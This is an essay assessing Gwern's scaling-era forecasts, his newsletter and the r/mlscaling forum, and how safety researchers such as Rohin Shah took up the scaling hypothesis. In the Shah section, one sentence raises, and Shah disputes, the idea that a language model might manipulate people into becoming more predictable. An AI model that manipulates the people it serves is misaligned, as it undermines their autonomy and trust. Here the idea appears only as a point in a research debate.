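The May issue covered MLP-Mixer, a Google image classifier that uses very simple layers and no attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate the parts of their input. It performed worse than the best designs, but the gap narrowed as the training set grew. Gwern took this as evidence that scale makes clever design unnecessary. He later noted, however, that such networks are "surprisingly competitive in research" but remain distinctly inferior and have not caught on in practice.

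The other result came from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. They had just overtaken the best image generators of the previous type. Gwern wrote that this was expected, given how well they scaled. A year later he wrote that nobody had foreseen their rise when they appeared in June 2020. The two remarks are compatible because one can extrapolate a method's progress only after someone has invented it. This is some evidence for the weak scaling hypothesis, because researchers had to find diffusion models before scale could make them good.

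Gwern's 2022 forecasts for media did well. He expected video generation to become mainly a matter of engineering and scale, and someone to get around to generating music. He was less successful with general agents. He hoped for a larger successor to Gato, a single DeepMind network that played games, chatted and controlled a robot arm. By his account, Google ended that work after ChatGPT, when it merged its two AI laboratories and assigned them to build a competitor, so the forecast was never properly tested. He also predicted no major progress in self-driving cars, but Waymo opened its driverless taxis to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024.

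Gwern also predicted that the largest vision models would simply stop being vulnerable to adversarial examples. His 2025 note reads "not yet proven, line of research abandoned", and he attributes the abandonment partly to a shift towards small models. He may be right about the cause, but the forecast still lacks support after three years. He similarly expected models to learn continually without special methods. He says later research strongly supports this, but that developers do not yet use it in practice.

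### Risk

Gwern said little about risk in these issues after his July 2020 remarks on the pandemic. He had suggested then that a "fast takeoff", the term for a sudden rise in AI abilities, should mean anything quicker than several decades, because institutions could not respond faster than that. In *December 2020 News* (2020) he linked without comment to a long draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on when transformative AI might arrive. In a footnote to the same issue, he complained that even experts imagine AI as a glorified calculator or a person in a robot suit, when the future would probably contain many kinds of minds with bizarre strengths and weaknesses.

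The January 2021 issue linked to a review of the year's alignment research, again without comment. Gwern also listed the days since various breakthroughs: 8,478 since a well-known type of recurrent network, 249 since GPT-3 and 27 since DALL·E and CLIP. He contrasted these counts with the view, still held by some people, that there was no need to worry for another 50 years. The list conveys how fast the field was moving, but it is weak evidence that progress was accelerating, because recent milestones always seem more numerous than old ones.

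In the same issue he reported that Dario Amodei and several other OpenAI researchers were leaving, most of them for an unnamed new organisation. The group included Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, who had worked on the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers. He compared them to the elves leaving Middle-earth. In May he named the organisation, Anthropic, and noted that it had raised $124 million for "reliable and steerable AI systems". He did not discuss why the group had left or how a second company built on scaling would affect competition. Anthropic later became one of OpenAI's main rivals.

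The May issue also linked without comment to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, in which Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write summaries that people preferred. OpenAI later used the same general method to turn its language models into ChatGPT. Gwern knew the subject well, and the same issue announced his own proposal for learning from preferences. But readers could not tell from the link that OpenAI's method would matter more to the public than anything else on the list.

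The 2022 review also barely mentions AI risk. Its list of "major things that could go wrong" covers hostile researchers, a weak economy and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, all threats to continued scaling. Neither the issues nor the review contains a forecast about AI risk that is specific enough to check.

### Testing scale alone

Besides pretraining large networks, leading developers now use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward when a model attempts a task. They also let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. It is therefore hard to credit the success of recent models to any one cause.

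OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shows the difficulty. OpenAI presented it as its largest model yet and a further step in scaling up pretraining. It scored 36.7 percent on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, up from 9.3 percent for the earlier GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 87.3 percent.

DeepSeek published a cleaner comparison in January 2025. It applied reinforcement learning to the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, rewarding correct answers. The model's success rate on AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent without further pretraining. A similar procedure on a model with 32 billion parameters reached only 47 percent. The gap suggests that pretraining still limits what reinforcement learning can add, although the two starting models differed in more than size.

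Gwern predicted some of this. In 2022 he expected more "really striking gains" from letting models reason in writing and then training them on their own best answers, and in a 2025 note he wrote that the gains had still not ended. He also said mathematics might bring a surprise, noting that AI had already solved a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Since then, AI systems have progressed to solving open research problems. The April 2021 issue included an early result on trading training for thinking time, from Andy Jones's work on the board game Hex.

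nostalgebraist's doubts about abstract reasoning have aged badly, but *larger language models may disappoint you* also allowed that language models "might end up as sub-systems in an AGI one day". A pretrained network inside a system that also learns from rewards and reasons at length fits that description. It equally fits the system Gwern imagined in 2020.

To isolate the effect of scale, a developer would have to train models of different sizes with the same design and on the same text, then compare them before any further training, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The sizes would have to extend to today's largest, and the developer would have to publish the results.

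## The r/mlscaling forum and the newsletter's influence

On 30 October 2020, five months after his GPT-3 commentary, Gwern announced r/mlscaling, a Reddit forum for research on large neural networks. An older forum, r/gwern, covered changes to his site. The announcement attracted little notice on LessWrong, where the *scaling laws* page shows it with 21 points and no comments.

In *ML Scaling Subreddit*, Gwern defines the forum's subject as machine learning with "big numbers", such as billions of parameters or millions of training examples. He compares this work to high-energy physics because it requires specialised methods and large investments, whereas most AI researchers work at a much smaller scale. His list of topics includes why large models work, what they are good for, who will pay for them and what the global consequences will be. He seldom discussed the global consequences in the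 newsletter.

Posts have tags for the type of item and often for the laboratory. "Emp" marks experimental results, and other tags include "Theory", "Hardware" and "Forecast". "OA", "DM", "G", "FB" and "MS" stand for OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

In its first months, the forum was close to a public version of Gwern's own reading list. Gwern had submitted 12 of the 13 posts listed together on one of its pages in about February 2021, and a user called disc_pl had submitted the other.

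### The same month in both places

Five of those 13 items also appear in *February 2021 News* (2021): OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, a theoretical paper on why scaling laws exist, Google's image-and-text model ALIGN, a DeepMind study of similar models, and a paper on translating the text inside pictures. Gwern had covered two more in earlier issues. One was the study of scaling in images, video and mathematics from *October 2020 News*, which he kept on the forum as an announcement.

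The other was DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model. His only comment on it in *January 2021 News* (2021) was "SuperGLUE falls". According to the forum post, Microsoft had released versions with 0.9 and 1.5 billion parameters, and DeBERTa scored 89.9 percent on SuperGLUE. GPT-3, over a hundred times as large, had scored much lower, though it had not been trained for those tasks.

Gwern left the remaining six out of both the January and February issues. Five of them were a protein model, two methods for training across many machines, a Facebook paper on training a model for many tasks at once, and a news story about the OECD's wish to measure how much computing power governments need. The sixth was a DeepMind paper on the problems of language models that stop learning after training. Their inability to keep learning was one of the main objections to GPT-3, so people who read only the newsletter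 missed something important.

The newsletter was better than the forum at connecting papers. The forum post on ALIGN gave only a title, but in the February issue Gwern explained that ALIGN resembled CLIP and was trained on 1.8 billion images, and he contrasted it with DeepMind's case for more elaborate designs. He also asked whether GANs, the leading image generators until diffusion models overtook them that spring, were "already dead". He paired the theoretical paper on scaling laws with a second one and linked to a commentary on both by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher.

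The forum was better for discussion than the newsletter, which did not prompt much conversation. By March 2021, the "Matters of Scale" heading in Gwern's emails linked to r/mlscaling, and the entry on grokking in the May issue linked to a discussion there. Gwern posted the January 2021 issue to LessWrong, where it has 18 points and no comments. On the same day, another user posted *Scaling Laws for Transfer* by itself and got three comments. These numbers are tiny, but one paper is easier to discuss than a long list of links that also covers sourdough and medieval poetry.

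### After the emails stopped

After issues stopped arriving, one reader wrote "I miss these" under the last one gwern sent through Substack, and another asked what had happened to June, July and August.

The forum took over part of the newsletter's role, since anyone who wanted new papers on scaling could find them there. But it had no genetics, book reviews or music, and its stream of posts was a poor substitute for the newsletter's selection. Gwern (2021), in *My ML Scaling bibliography*, called r/mlscaling "an excellent resource now" but offered an organised list of papers for readers who might prefer something more compact than "an endlessly growing subreddit". Like the newsletter, the list depended on one person's spare time, and when a reader asked why a DeepMind paper was missing, he replied only "Backlogged."

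Gwern also used Reddit for longer writing, and first posted his two-year review of the scaling hypothesis there. He kept adding links and remarks to the monthly newsletter pages, though he no longer emailed them. In *February 2025 News* (2025), for example, he comments on an essay by Ege Erdil about the pace of AI progress, saying that a "compute drought" is ending as developers begin to train on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. On the same page he announces a "blog" for things he has written on other sites, twelve years after he told LessWrong that gwern.net had no natural place for one.

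In August 2026, *The Scaling Hypothesis* still recommended r/mlscaling to readers who wanted more research on the subject. Gwern has revised the essay often enough that he would probably have removed the recommendation if the forum had become inactive, but it doesn't show how many people post there. He also continues to select research himself in the *‘AI scaling’ directory*, which has entries from 2026.

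### What readers did with the argument

The size of the mailing list is weak evidence of influence, because nobody knows how many of the 5,000 or so subscribers read the part of the May 2020 issue on GPT-3. LessWrong scores are not much better evidence, though they suggest that Gwern's lists of links had a small audience there. His 2021 bibliography has 35 points, while nostalgebraist's 2022 post on the implications of Chinchilla has 425.

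Rohin Shah's response is better evidence. Shah, who worked at DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, made the essay the highlight of a 2021 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, his weekly digest of AI safety research. He illustrated the argument with his own example of someone who starts with six eggs and finds another fourteen. A model that cannot add is unlikely to predict the total. Shah considered the scaling hypothesis "easily the most important hypothesis" for forecasting AI and knew of no better public account of it. He agreed with Gwern that it was a bit shocking how few people took it seriously.

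But he doubted that it had changed much in his own field. As far as he could tell, its main effect was to make expecting powerful AI soon more fashionable among safety researchers, with little effect on their research. He did know three or four researchers who had changed what they worked on after changing their minds about scaling. He did not say what had persuaded them, and GPT-3 alone could have done so.

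Shah also drew a conclusion about safety research from the hypothesis. He argued that if large models get their abilities from huge amounts of varied data, the data should matter much more than the training objective. In the comments he estimated that choosing an objective involves perhaps tens of bits of information, while a dataset contributes millions. Models trained to predict the next word should therefore be similar to models trained to fill in missing words. It would then be a mistake to assume that a language model is "trying" to predict text and might, for instance, manipulate people into becoming more predictable.

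Another commenter objected that even if some dataset would produce a safe model under either objective, the choice of objective could still make a safe model much more or less likely. Shah accepted that his argument did not rule this out but still believed the conclusion. Safety researchers were now using the scaling hypothesis as a premise, which is stronger evidence of its influence than praise would be.

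The clearest testimony from a reader comes from a LessWrong discussion in the summer of 2020. Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, had written a post asking whether the world was in an "AI overhang", in which any large company could already afford to build far more powerful systems. One participant told Gwern that "AI anxiety" first appeared in their diary on 3 June, in an entry that linked to his May newsletter. The email didn't go out until 6 June, so this reader had presumably found the newsletter on the website, and subscriber counts don't include people who read it there.

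Even this reader could have been reacting to GPT-3 as well as to Gwern. The same problem affects *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, a LessWrong post from that July by the user orthonormal, who wrote that GPT-3 had led them to think transformative AI might need no further conceptual breakthroughs.

Jones later did scaling research of his own. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) addresses the problem that only a few institutions can afford the largest experiments. Jones trained versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learns by playing against itself, on the board game Hex, and showed that results on small boards could predict results on larger ones. This made it possible to study scaling on a modest budget.

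Gwern linked to the paper in the April 2021 issue and picked out two findings. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about 66 percent of games, or odds of two to one, and ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much computation during play. The newsletter may have influenced the paper, though the abstract credits earlier experiments on extrapolating from small models. Influence may also have run the other way, since Gwern had recommended Jones's guide to debugging reinforcement learning a month earlier.

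Gwern's reputation grew once scaling had succeeded. In November 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him as one of the first people to foresee this. The scaling directory also lists a 2025 piece about a visit to BAIR, the AI laboratory at Berkeley, and a 2026 set of questions for Hans Moravec, whose forecasts Gwern had praised in 2020. All this shows that people later valued his judgement, but it is little evidence of whether they acted on it in 2020, when it would have mattered most.

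### Would anyone else have scaled?

Under Jones's post, a reader asked why Google, which invented the transformer, would not already have trained such models in private. Gwern answered, as in his essay, that OpenAI's rivals lacked conviction. He thought OpenAI had less to lose by betting on scaling, because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. Another reader asked whether there was at least a 30 percent chance that Google was right to hold back. Someone agreed that there was but said a 70 percent chance of being first with a trillion-dollar technology was easily worth a billion dollars.

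In August 2020, participants in another LessWrong discussion used Gwern's reply as evidence in debating whether OpenAI was increasing the risk of an existential catastrophe. One defence of the company was that using the available computing power early would leave less room for a sudden jump later. A critic answered that this works only if progress slows before anyone reaches human-level AI. The critic added that if Gwern was right that nobody else with the money was interested, much larger models would not have appeared for years without OpenAI, and the company was bringing the danger closer.

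The main reply was that models were growing anyway. Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built its 17-billion-parameter model mostly to test software. Companies could see that bigger models worked better without having a theory of intelligence. On this view, OpenAI's conviction put it a few years ahead at most, too little to make much difference to safety research.

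Gwern agreed that scaling would happen eventually but thought a few years could decide who got there first. A few years was also a large share of the time remaining for anyone who expected human-level AI by about 2028, as Shane Legg of DeepMind long had. Gwern argued that large-scale research needs some combination of money and fanaticism, and that established companies had very little fanaticism. Many companies could have paid for the same experiment before AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, but by his account nobody tried until the hardware cost about $1,000. Someone replied that it is hard to be fanatical without results, and that by 2020 AI had plenty of them.

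Rivals did follow, as predicted in the reply, and several had models of about GPT-3's size within a year. But all of them had seen GPT-3, so their speed shows only how long it takes to copy a success. It does not answer the critic's question about how long they would have waited if OpenAI had not built GPT-3.

One reader worried about Gwern's reply getting much attention because it effectively made a persuasive case for other companies to compete with OpenAI. Another thought executives would envy a competitor without reading it, and that OpenAI had already given them a much better reason than the reply did by selling access to GPT-3.

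There is no good evidence that Gwern changed any laboratory's plans. OpenAI did not get the idea of scaling from him, since it had published its scaling laws and trained GPT-3 before he wrote the commentary. In 2022, Gwern wrote that DeepMind and Google's other AI group had both "moved enormously towards scaling" since May 2020, DeepMind fairly quickly. He attributed this to how well scaling had worked. He thought researchers at Facebook were taking it up grudgingly because they needed results worth publishing, while Yann LeCun, the company's best-known AI scientist, continued to scoff at it.
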